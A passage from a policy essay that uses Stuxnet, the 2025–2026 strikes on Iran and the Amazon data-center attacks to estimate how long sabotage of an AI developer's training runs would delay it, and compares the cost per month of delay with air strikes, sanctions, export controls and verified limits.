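Damaged equipment would be harder for an AI developer to replace than it was for Iran. Iran could draw on its stock of spare IR-1 centrifuges, but a developer is unlikely to keep a data center's worth of spare chips idle. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware "for months or years if they desired." A state with that much influence over suppliers might not need sabotage to delay a project.

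An AI developer can protect its progress from sabotage much better than Iran could, because it can regularly save copies of a half-trained model, called checkpoints, and keep them on several continents. Enriched uranium also survives the loss of centrifuges, but Iran could not make copies of it.

Knowledge matters even more over a longer period. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum 2025) argues that sabotage could slow AI but probably not halt it, because researchers would keep finding better methods and designing better chips. Eventually a developer could match today's best models without a huge data center. The computing needed to reach a given level of AI keeps falling, whereas a bomb's worth of uranium takes as much separative work now as it did in 2006. If sabotage delays an AI project by two years, the project may by then no longer need the kind of site that was easy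 to attack.

The kind of training also matters. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from May 2025, suggests that large pre-training runs, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data, could be relatively easy to sabotage. But if an existing model needed only a little further training, known as post-training, to gain a dangerous ability, other states might not notice in time.

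### Data centers hit in the 2026 war

The war with Iran provided the first good evidence of how long data centers stay down after an attack. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* reports that Iran hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates with Shahed 136 drones on March 1, 2026. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power, and water from fighting the fires caused further damage, Amazon told customers (Fortune, 2026). Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third data center, in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*.

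Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* reports that at the end of April, Amazon expected the repairs to take several months. In mid-September, six and a half months after the strikes, Amazon told customers that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the company was still replacing the equipment and would give an update "in the coming months". But most customers had already resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

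The attacks put some of the facilities out of action for more than half a year, but much of their work resumed elsewhere. A backup in the same region as the original may not survive an attack. Amazon divides each region into separate zones so that one can take over when another fails, but in Bahrain the damage affected several zones at once and was more than the system could withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

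These were commercial cloud facilities, where an ordinary customer needs only a small part of another data center to move. A training run that fills a giant site would be harder to move because it needs another site of that size, and computing capacity is scarce. Money alone also does not restore a site quickly. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, and still could not give a date for restoring service.

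The attack was also overt. Iran was at war, and its Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility, saying that Amazon supported the American military. The strikes show that physical attacks can cause long outages, but they provide little evidence about what covert sabotage could achieve.

### How much time each kind of attack would buy

Suppose a developer plans a 90-day training run and saves a checkpoint every day. If an attack visibly crashes the run, the developer restarts from the last checkpoint and loses at most a day's work plus the restart time. If attacks crashed the run every third day and erased a full day's work each time, the project would make two days' progress in every three, and the run would take 135 days. But crashes that regular would look suspicious, and the developer could reduce the losses by saving every hour.

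Disrupting the power or cooling delays the project for as long as the repair takes, unless the work can move to another site. If replacing a transformer took three weeks, in line with Heinonen's estimate for Natanz, the training run would lose three weeks.

Hidden corruption stops helping the saboteur once the developer finds it, so the delay depends on how long it goes unnoticed. If the corruption spoils a training run for 45 days before the developer notices, and finding the last clean checkpoint takes another 15, the project loses two months. It loses more if the developer has no clean checkpoint and has to restart the run.

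This two-month delay requires an attack that ruins the model without the developer noticing. If the corruption only makes the model learn 10% more slowly, 45 days of it delays the project by about four and a half days, and the developer may keep the model. If it makes the model useless, the tests that developers run during training will probably reveal this before the 45 days are up. Developers can give a half-trained model problems with known answers, an easy check that Fast16's victims lacked. The corruption could still cause a longer delay if the developer lost confidence in its systems. The developer might throw away a usable model because it could not be sure what else was wrong, just as Iran's engineers reportedly shut down working centrifuges.

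For destroyed chips, the formula used for Iran's centrifuges applies: the delay is the replacement time multiplied by the share of capacity lost. If the developer has five equal data centers and loses one for a year,

delay = 12 months × 1/5 = 2.4 months

If its total capacity doubles during that year, it can make up the lost work in about half the time, or 1.2 months. But if no other site could run the project, the delay is the full 12 months. The 12-month figure is an assumption, but a reasonable one, since Amazon had not restored its damaged sites after six and a half months.

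### Setting the delay against a rival's lead

Whether a two-month delay matters depends partly on how far apart the leading developers are. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. It also finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

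Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as reported by Business Today (2026), says the gap between the two countries has "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7% ahead in March. This is compatible with Epoch AI's longer estimate because gaining the last few percent can take months. Stanford compares scores at one moment, while Epoch AI measures how long a follower takes to reach the leader's earlier score.

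Kimi K3, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July, revived the argument. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot AI published those results itself and may have chosen benchmarks that suited its model. Leads of four and seven months are therefore reasonable to use.

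| Attack on the leader (illustrative) | Delay | A 7-month lead becomes | A 4-month lead becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible crash, with daily checkpoints | 1 day | Almost 7 months | Almost 4 months |
| Power or cooling out for three weeks | 0.7 months | 6.3 months | 3.3 months |
| Hidden corruption found after 45 days | 2 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| One of five equal sites lost for a year | 2.4 months | 4.6 months | 1.6 months |
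| The only suitable site lost for a year | 12 months | 5 months behind | 8 months behind |

A state that only wants to keep a rival from getting too far ahead could gain a good deal from a successful covert operation. A two-month delay would halve a four-month lead, and could be very valuable if AI systems had begun to speed up AI research.

The benefit is much smaller if the aim is to delay superintelligence. If a saboteur sets the leader back by 12 months but another developer is only four months behind, the first superintelligence arrives only four months later. Other American companies are probably closer to the leader than Chinese ones are, so the delay might be only weeks. To gain more time, the saboteur would have to hold up every developer near the front. The United States and Israel did not have this problem at Natanz, because no second Iranian program was ready to take over.

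A developer with more computing power can also absorb an attack more easily. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Losing a data center of a given size would remove a small part of the larger company's capacity and perhaps most of a smaller one's. Sabotage may therefore work better for a leader trying to hold back a follower than the reverse, although MAIM is mainly supposed to restrain leaders.

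### Knowing what to attack, and when

A saboteur also has to recognize a dangerous project. Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI development involves no event as unmistakable as a missile launch. A country could move toward superintelligence in many small steps, none of which seems worth a confrontation.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers, is a clear enough line. They add that threats can work even when they are somewhat vague. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a line need not be precise, but other states still have to find out when someone has crossed it.

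Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that states could reliably observe their rivals' progress in AI. Chips and data centers are fairly easy to count, but progress also comes from better algorithms, model designs and uses of data, which are harder to track. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had needed far less computing than comparable American models, and senior American policymakers said it surprised them. Arnold also expects the work to take place in many laboratories at once, and worries that spying on all of them could itself cause a crisis, since it could also help a state steal what it needs to win the race.

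A state might miss a real bid for dominance, or it might sabotage a harmless project. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 large build-ups of chips are bids for dominance, and that an intelligence agency flags 80% of these but also 10% of the harmless ones. It would flag 40 dangerous projects and 95 harmless ones, so about 70% of the projects it flagged would be harmless.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information makes conflict more likely, but blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. That is fair if states would sabotage one another anyway, but otherwise encouraging them to prepare for sabotage adds to the danger. The inspections they propose would help, but regular inspections at Natanz did not settle how long Stuxnet delayed enrichment. A saboteur who corrupts a training run would know even less about whether the sabotage had worked.

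Sabotage also takes time to prepare. Olympic Games needed about a year and a half to get from Bush's approval to Natanz. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give an intelligence recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, while another critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could take only days or weeks. Even on the longer estimates, a state that began planning when it saw the recursion start might be too late. It would need access to the project beforehand, as the United States had to Iranian networks under Nitro Zeus, and would have to keep that access hidden. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely make such preparations, which makes this plausible but does not guarantee that the access would still work when needed.

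### Whether the threat would change anyone's mind

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a government that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. They conclude, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a government threatened with sabotage may as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails.

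Some invented numbers make this clearer. Let superintelligence be worth 100 to a government, let the attempt cost 5, and suppose that sabotage would stop it 90% of the time. Stopping is worth nothing, but carrying on is worth

0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5

The government carries on, even though it will probably fail. Rivals could change this by threatening something besides the project. If a failed attempt also brought other losses of 20, carrying on would be worth 5 − 0.9 × 20 = −13, and the government would stop. Covert sabotage does not normally impose such losses, so rivals would have to threaten action higher up the escalation ladder.

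Hendrycks and Khoja propose a better solution, which is to tie the threat to especially dangerous practices, above all an intelligence recursion. A government could then avoid sabotage without giving up AI. If a slower program that rivals would tolerate is worth 30 and a rush to superintelligence is worth 5, the government should prefer the slower program. This answers RAND's objection in principle, but only if rivals can tell the two kinds of program apart and will leave the slower one alone.

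They also argue that the threat is useful even against a government determined to race, because the government would have to spend time and money protecting itself. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data center could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. If an ordinary one takes a year, going underground adds two to four years, a longer delay than any of the attacks in the table would cause. But the developer could keep training above ground in the meantime, and may decide that spare sites and distant backups are enough protection. The Emirates have been considering underground data centers since the Iranian strikes, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

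Critics also doubt that states would go through with the more serious attacks. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, and that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

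Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms change, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Governments may well come to see superintelligence as a mortal threat, but the warning might be much less clear than it was for nuclear weapons, which had destroyed two cities before anyone built a strategy around them. For now, the critics seem right about physical attacks between nuclear powers. Covert sabotage is easier to imagine, but on the figures above it would probably delay a project by weeks or a couple of months, and the attacks that might delay it by a year would be acts of war.

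### Whether sabotage would keep working

A delay of two months would be more useful if a saboteur could cause it repeatedly. A project that lost two months out of every six to sabotage would take three years instead of two. To stop progress completely, the saboteur would have to cause a month of delay every month.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* questions whether this is possible, because each operation may use up a method and prompt the victim to strengthen its defenses. Suppose the first operation costs two months, and each later one costs half as much as the one before. The total is

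2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 months

No number of further operations would push it past four months, which is less than the average American lead over China.

Attackers could still damage Iran's enrichment program more than a decade after Stuxnet, but by then they had given up most of their secrecy.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear something similar with AI. A leading project could use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix flaws in its software, and AI could improve its physical surveillance. If this made covert sabotage and cyberattacks impractical, missiles would be the only option left, and a mistaken belief about what was happening in one data center could start a nuclear crisis. They admit nobody yet knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

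In 2026, AI helped researchers finally work out what Fast16 did, which is some evidence that AI can help defenders. If it can also work out what went wrong in a corrupted training run, the 45 days in the example might shrink to a few. However, the researchers already had a copy of Fast16 and knew it was malware, whereas a developer would first have to suspect that something was wrong. Attackers can use AI too, though the leading developer will usually have the best models to defend itself with.

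Governments also have good reasons, unrelated to MAIM, to improve security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that MAIM needs security strong enough to keep dangerous models away from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to spy on and sabotage the project. It is hard to see how a developer could aim for that level of security, or why its government would allow it.

Recent proposals mostly favor making sabotage harder or less tempting. Two of the RAND critics have since suggested alternatives to MAIM. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, calls for an American strategy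 to deter theft and sabotage by committing in advance to responses such as economic sanctions. Greater resilience would shorten the delay from any single attack, making Americans safer from sabotage but also removing some of the vulnerability MAIM depends on.

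## Whether covert action would be the cheapest restraint

A delay of two months could still be worth having if it cost very little. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that sabotaging a threatening AI project would be relatively easy, and Stuxnet can look cheap compared with a war. But a government can also slow a rival with air strikes, sanctions, export controls or negotiated limits. To choose sensibly, it has to compare what each option costs with how much delay it causes.

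### The cost of a month

A simple measure for sabotage is

cost per month of useful delay = (D + I + A + p × H) / M

where

- D is the cost of developing and testing the attack
- I is the cost of the intelligence it needs
- A is the value of the access it uses up, such as an agent who has to leave or a software flaw that everyone then fixes
- p is the chance that the target retaliates, and H is the harm if it does
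- M is the number of months of useful delay

A month of delay is useful if the saboteur gains something from it, such as time to negotiate. Delaying a project that was failing anyway gains nothing. If the operation might not work, M must be the average delay, so an attack with an even chance of causing a four-month delay or none counts as two months. Other instruments have other costs, such as the trade lost to sanctions, but one can divide those by the months gained in the same way.

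### Why the price of the malware is a poor guide

Writing malware is fairly cheap. In *The Economics of Cyberwar*, Bellovin suggests that unknown software flaws like the four that Stuxnet exploited might sell for $100,000. If that is the price of each, the four were worth $400,000. Ten programmers at $200,000 a year would add $6 million over three years.

Most of the money probably went to intelligence, which Slayton (2017) identifies as the main expense in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*. Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University, points out that a spy can copy files from a computer, but much of what engineers know about running a plant is not on any computer. To learn how Natanz controlled the pressure in its centrifuges, the attackers needed people on the ground, which is expensive and risky.

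In a passage quoted in Schneier's *More on Stuxnet* (2013), Langner estimates that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack, with most of that money spent on the valve attack. If he is right, attackers who did not mind Iran noticing could have spent less than half as much. But this would have raised the chance of retaliation, so a higher p would have offset some of the saving in D.

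The price of the code also leaves out the value of what else the attackers could have done with their access. Someone who can get malware into a plant can usually get information out of it. If the sabotage exposes that person, the attackers may lose track of the program's progress just when they need to judge whether the sabotage worked.

A fair estimate of the cost of covert action also includes failed attempts. The cost of the months that Stuxnet gained, for example, might include some of what the CIA had already spent on tampering with Iran's supplies.

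### What Stuxnet cost

Neither government has published a budget for Olympic Games. The most careful estimate comes from Slayton's cost-benefit analysis of the operation, *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017). According to her summary in *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars, while Iran probably spent only tens of millions on defense. This contradicts the common belief that cyberattacks are cheap for the attacker and expensive for the defender. But she also found that both sides seemed to value Iran's nuclear program at around $10 billion a year, so their leaders were unlikely to worry much about either cost.

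Slayton calls these order-of-magnitude estimates, meaning the true cost could be several times higher or lower. Brandon Valeriano, who reviewed the study, objected that Stuxnet was probably an outlier. She replied that an influential case is worth studying even if it is not typical. That is a good reason to study Stuxnet, but not to estimate the cost of other operations from it, and she agrees that there is little basis for generalizing.

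Another estimate is less firm. According to SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware*, Michael Hayden, who ran the CIA at the time, reportedly told one of *de Volkskrant*'s sources that Stuxnet cost $1–2 billion to develop. Hayden was in a position to know, but the figure reached the public thirdhand. Two well-known security researchers, Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen, doubted it. In *Stuxnet*, a post on his security blog, Cluley also found it hard to take seriously without an explanation of the calculation.

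Part of the disagreement may arise because some estimates cover only the code and others cover the whole operation. A reader's comment under Cluley's post reports that Raiu put the cost of creating Stuxnet at $20 million and the cost of the whole operation at $1 billion, which would make the code 2% of the total. The comment is weak evidence for either number, but a gap of that kind is plausible, so estimates of a few million dollars and of a billion could both be roughly right.

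Vićić and colleagues give a higher figure, writing that the two countries spent billions of dollars trying to keep the worm secret. They do not break this down, so it adds little to the other figures.

The table below combines three possible costs with three possible delays from the range that inspection data support. Slayton thinks the delay was less than three months. Each total includes another $100 million for lost access and retaliation. About half of that reflects the tens of millions of dollars that Iran's attacks cost American banks, and the rest is a guess.

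| Cost of the operation | If it gained 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $400 million a month | $133 million | $67 million |
| $1 billion | $1.1 billion | $367 million | $183 million |
| $2 billion | $2.1 billion | $700 million | $350 million |

If a year's delay was also worth roughly $10 billion, each month was worth about $830 million. Stuxnet was then worth its cost unless it cost $1 billion or more and gained only about a month. Even an inefficient operation could therefore cost less than the delay was worth.

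### Bombs, sanctions and the 2015 agreement

The American air strikes of June 2025 were not obviously more expensive than Stuxnet per month of delay. Bilmes (2025), in *Costs of United States Military Activities in the Wider Middle East*, estimates that American operations against Iran in fiscal year 2025, including the strikes, cost $2.04–2.25 billion. The Pentagon thought the strikes had set the program back one to two years, according to Al-Monitor's *Pentagon* (2025). That is about $85–190 million per month of delay, a range that includes the $133 million in the table's most favorable row.

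But these figures make the strikes look better than they were. They leave out what Israel spent on its 12-day campaign. An early American intelligence assessment put the setback at only months, according to razomua.media's *US strikes Iran's nuclear facilities*. If the setback was three months, each month of delay cost about $700 million. Eight months after the strikes, the United States and Israel decided they had to attack again.

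The 2026 war has been far more expensive. A Pentagon official told Congress that it had cost about $25 billion, but CBS News' *Iran war's true cost closer to $50 billion, not $25 billion* reports that this figure did not fully count damaged bases and equipment, so, like the price of malware, it understated the full cost. The news agency JNS cites independent estimates of $34–42 billion from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and $31–41 billion from the American Enterprise Institute. By late October the US military had spent over $47 billion, according to Stewart's *US costs of Iran war rise to over $47 billion* (2026).

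Even if the war delays Iran's program by five years, its $47 billion cost works out to about $780 million per month of delay. The cost to the wider economy is higher. Moody's Analytics estimated that the war had cost American taxpayers and consumers at least $132 billion by June (Fortune, 2026). The Pentagon's watchdog also described troop deaths, destroyed aircraft and strained weapons stockpiles (AP, 2026). Meanwhile, Iran refused to give up its highly enriched uranium (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Iran War Has Cost $25 Billion So Far, Pentagon Says*).

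The cost of sanctions is harder to estimate because most of it is trade that never takes place. Slayton treats the revenue the United States and Iran were both willing to lose as a sign of how much they cared about the program. If American losses were close to her figure of $10 billion a year, sanctions cost far more than Stuxnet did. Sanctions also did not stop Iran from enriching uranium.

The 2015 agreement took nearly two years to negotiate, according to Dawn (2026), and held Iran to its enrichment limits for about four years. Its direct cost was mainly the time of diplomats and inspectors. However, Iran might not have signed without the earlier sanctions. If three years of sanctions at $10 billion a year were needed to get the agreement, it cost about $625 million for each of its 48 months, nearly five times the $133 million for Stuxnet. Critics would also count the sanctions relief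 as a cost, because it gave Iran money to spend on other things.

A month of restraint may have cost less through Stuxnet than through the agreement, but Stuxnet could not have provided 48 months of it at any price. Comparing instruments by cost per month is useful only when each can provide as many months as a government needs.

| Instrument | Direct cost to the United States | Delay | How easily it can end | Effect on inspection |
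|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Probably hundreds of millions | About 1–6 months | Iran replaces the machines | Inspectors kept their access |
| June 2025 strikes | $2.0–2.3 billion | Months to 2 years | Iran has to rebuild the plants | Iran barred inspectors from the bombed sites |
| Sanctions | Lost trade, with no agreed total | Unclear | A government can lift them | Iran later cut inspections to press for relief |
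| 2015 agreement | Diplomacy and sanctions relief, plus some share of earlier sanctions | About 4 years | Either side can leave | Inspectors could see much more |

Sanctions have an advantage over sabotage in bargaining because a government can offer to lift them. It cannot offer to undo the damage to a centrifuge, and it cannot easily promise to stop a campaign that it will not admit to.

Without inspections, a government does not know how much more it needs to delay a program. In September 2026 the IAEA still could not establish the size, composition or location of Iran's uranium stockpile, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The strikes may have delayed the program longer than Stuxnet did, but they left everyone much less certain how long the delay would last.

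### A weaker state's project and a peer's

The cost of sabotaging an AI project depends heavily on whose project it is. Slayton argues that neither attackers nor defenders have a general advantage in cyberspace, and that the balance depends on how well each side manages complex technology and how complicated its goals are. A leading AI developer is likely to be much better at computer security than the engineers at Natanz were, so quietly corrupting its training runs might cost more than Stuxnet did. Cutting off its power is a simpler goal and could cost less.

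AI may also change how much covert action costs. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. Skilled labor was the main cost of Stuxnet for both attackers and defenders, so AI that can replace some of it could make both attack and defense cheaper. It would do much less to reduce losses from retaliation.

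In a hypothetical attack on a weaker state that could do little in response, developing it, gathering intelligence and losing access would cost the saboteur $500 million. A 50% chance of retaliation that would do $200 million of harm adds an expected $100 million, for a total of $600 million. If the attack delays the project by two months, each month of delay costs $300 million.

If the target is a nuclear-armed peer with equally good hackers, the operation costs $1 billion because the target's security is better. The chance of retaliation is again 50%, but the peer can disable one of the saboteur's large data centers for a year, at a total loss of $40 billion. The expected cost is $21 billion, or $10.5 billion for each of the two months.

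The next table compares sabotage with export controls and verified limits. All the numbers are invented, including the allowance for trade retaliation by a peer country against export controls.

| Target and instrument | Cost before retaliation | Expected retaliation | Delay | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker state: sabotage | $0.5 billion | $0.1 billion | 2 months | $0.3 billion |
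| Weaker state: export controls | $2.4 billion | Negligible | 6 months | $0.4 billion |
| Weaker state: verified limits | $6 billion | None | 12 months | $0.5 billion |
| Peer: sabotage | $1 billion | $20 billion | 2 months | $10.5 billion |
| Peer: export controls | $6 billion | $3 billion | 6 months | $1.5 billion |
| Peer: verified limits | $36 billion | None | 12 months | $3 billion |

Sabotage is the cheapest option against the weaker state, and would be even if retaliation were certain. Against the peer it is the most expensive by a wide margin, although the operation itself costs only twice as much as it does against the weaker state. To match export controls at $1.5 billion a month, two months of sabotage could cost at most $3 billion, including $2 billion for expected retaliation. Since retaliation would cost $40 billion, its probability would have to be 5% or less.

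The saboteur could spend more on hiding the attack. Each percentage point cut from the chance of retaliation saves an expected $400 million against the peer, but only $2 million against the weaker state. Elaborate concealment therefore quickly pays for itself against the peer. Against the weaker state, eliminating the risk of retaliation entirely would save at most $200 million. If Langner's estimate applied and half the $500 million went on concealment, that would be $50 million more than the saving, though a hidden attack might also last longer. Concealment is therefore probably most valuable against the states best able to detect the attack.

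These figures also leave out the risk of war. Even a 0.1% chance of a war that cost the saboteur $10 trillion would add $10 billion to the expected cost. Nobody can estimate the probability well enough to tell 0.1% from 0.01%, but that difference would change the expected cost by $9 billion, more than any item in the development budget.

Retaliation in kind can also cancel the benefit of sabotage. If a country four months behind delays the leader by two months, it halves the gap. If the leader then delays that country by two months, the gap returns to four months, and both have paid for an operation. The exception is a state that fears superintelligence no matter who builds it, since it would count both delays as gains. But it would have to be unusually willing to lose its own data centers.

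Sabotaging the weaker state raises a different problem, because a delay of months may not be useful. A country far behind could download a model that trails the frontier by a few months instead of training its own. If it did, spoiling its training run would achieve very little. Limiting how many chips it has to run models on would probably matter more.

### Export controls and verified limits

Export controls slow a project by making the best chips scarce. They don't require secret access to a data center, and a government can loosen or tighten them as circumstances change. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend them too, but mainly to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. They suggest tracking shipments and adding a feature to each chip that reports its location.

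Export controls would work slowly against a great power. They do not remove the chips it already has, and smugglers can get around them. They also give it a strong reason to make its own chips, so the delay they cause may shrink as exporters' lost sales add up. DeepSeek's R1 showed that a developer with less computing power can make up some of the difference with better methods.

Export controls are also available only to states that control something the target needs. The United States and its allies dominate the supply of the best chips, so they can restrict China's access to them. China cannot do the same to an American project, though it could restrict minerals or components that chipmakers depend on. For a follower without such leverage, sabotage could be the only way to slow a leader without its consent, and therefore the cheapest.

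Under verified limits, every party would accept restrictions that the others could check. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes building the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development before governments agree to use them. It rates the risk of war as high in a world that relies on threats of sabotage and low under a verified halt. It also rates the risk of losing control of AI as lower under a halt. These ratings are the judgments of an institute that favors a halt, but the difference in war risk seems reasonable because an agreement does not require anyone to attack.

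The main cost of verified limits is the AI benefits that the parties forgo. A dominant state could offer a weaker one money or technology in exchange for limits on the weaker state alone. A peer would insist on equal limits, which is why the table lists the cost of that agreement as $36 billion instead of $6 billion. If the forgone benefits were four times as large, limits would cost more per month than sabotage and the resulting retaliation combined.

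A more serious problem is that a negotiation as long as the one with Iran would far outlast the average American lead over China. But sabotage also takes a long time to prepare, as Olympic Games did. Governments that wait for a crisis would probably be too late to use either, and preparing for verification at least does not look like preparing for an attack.

### Who would share the work

Israel was a natural partner at Natanz because it was more exposed to an Iranian bomb than any other country. An equivalent partner for AI is harder to find. If a race for dominance endangers every state, as Hendrycks and colleagues argue, many countries would benefit from a delay and could free-ride on whichever country caused it.

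Taiwan is the closest equivalent to Israel if the target is a Chinese project. China claims the island, and a Chinese military advantage would threaten Taiwan before it threatened most American allies. Taiwan could offer people who know China well and detailed knowledge of chip production. But it would be much more vulnerable to retaliation than Israel was, and it could not credibly threaten to bomb Chinese data centers by itself. Without a threat like Israel's, Taiwan would have less influence over the operation, and Washington would have less reason to tell it everything.

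If the target were an American project, China would be the most exposed state and also the only one with resources close to those of the United States. China would have no stronger partner to share the burden. Russia might help, but it could also wait for China to act and benefit anyway.

Some smaller states could contribute access, as the Dutch reportedly did at Natanz. A country whose companies maintain chipmaking equipment, or that hosts a foreign developer's data centers, might be able to get an agent or altered hardware inside. These countries also have the most business to lose. Suppose a two-month delay is worth $1 billion to such an ally, but there is a 10% chance of exposure that would cost its exporters $20 billion. The ally's expected loss is $2 billion, so it should refuse unless its partner pays it more than $1 billion. That payment would add more than $500 million to the partner's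 cost for each month of delay.

An intelligence service might still agree, because it would not bear the commercial loss. Wim Voermans, a constitutional law professor, says in Leiden University's *Government unaware of Dutch involvement in Iran nuclear weapons programme sabotage* (2024) that the Dutch service's reported secrecy toward its own cabinet "should definitely not be possible." After that experience, a government with valuable exports has good reason to insist that its ministers decide, and they would be more likely than the service to refuse.

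Partners would not add much deniability either. If any of five unrelated states could have carried out an attack, a target with no other evidence can give each a 20% chance of being responsible. Very few states could get deep inside a leading AI project, so the target would start with far fewer suspects. If those few were all allies of the same great power, the target could hold that power responsible for the attack no matter which of them wrote the code.

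Iran avoided an open confrontation over Stuxnet even though it had little doubt about who was responsible, and a peer might do the same. But the peer could also retaliate by secretly sabotaging the attacker's data centers, which would impose most of the expected cost in the example above without either side admitting to its sabotage.

An American operation against a Chinese AI project would probably involve close allies who share intelligence, with the United States running it and bearing most of the cost. A full partnership like the one with Israel seems much less likely.

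### The case that sabotage is cheapest

When the stakes are high, sabotage can be worth its cost even if it achieves very little. By Slayton's valuation, an operation like Stuxnet that cost $400 million in total would have paid for itself after about two weeks of delay. If superintelligence would be as dangerous as MAIM's supporters think, delaying it by a month would be worth far more than delaying Iranian enrichment by a month.

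Governments would also have spent some of this money anyway. The United States would have spied on Natanz even without plans to sabotage it. If $150 million of the $400 million paid for intelligence it would have gathered regardless, three months of delay cost only about $83 million per month. Intelligence agencies also have strong reasons to watch rival AI projects, so some of the spending there would likewise happen without any sabotage.

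Sabotage does not need the target's agreement or the cooperation of other trading nations, and it can run alongside sanctions or talks. Nobody is known to have died because of Stuxnet. If it helped keep Israel from attacking Iran, the saving could have exceeded the whole budget. Lowering the chance of a $47 billion war by two percentage points is worth $940 million.

### The case that it only looks cheap

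If sabotage instead raised the chance of that war by two percentage points, the $940 million would be a cost rather than a saving. Slayton thinks Stuxnet probably strengthened Iran's resolve to enrich uranium and encouraged it to develop its own cyber operations. In *Mutually assured cyber destruction?*, Horovitz recalls learning at a 2013 conference in Tel Aviv that specialists had come to see the worm as a terrible mistake. Their view shows that doubts reached Israel early, but not how much harm Stuxnet did.

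An essay in War on the Rocks warns against trusting claims that such operations do or do not cause blowback, because cause and effect are so hard to separate here. The warning is fair, and it means that blowback, the most important downside of covert action, is also the least certain. A budget of a few hundred million dollars looks precise only because it leaves out blowback.

Much of the remaining cost also falls on people who had no say in the operation. The owners of the infected computers had to clean them, and American banks had to cover the costs of Iran's retaliation. The saboteurs may honestly think an operation was cheap because they don't pay these costs.

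In hindsight, Stuxnet also makes sabotage seem safer than it was. Iran's retaliation was mild, but the planners could not have known it would be. An operation with a 5% chance of causing a $47 billion war has an expected cost of $2.35 billion from that risk alone, even if no war follows. The public also hears more about striking successes than about failures. If each attempt costs $400 million and only one in four works, a success that delays a project by three months costs $1.6 billion on average, or more than $500 million per month of delay.

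M itself can sometimes be negative. If the April 2021 explosion at Natanz contributed to Iran's move to 60% enrichment, Israel may have spent money on an operation that shortened the time it was trying to lengthen.

An AI developer could respond similarly by moving its most advanced work to secret or heavily guarded sites and barring foreign inspectors. That would make verified limits harder to negotiate. If sabotage delayed a project by two months but made an agreement that would delay it by 12 months 20 percentage points less likely, the saboteur would lose an expected 2.4 months of delay to gain two.
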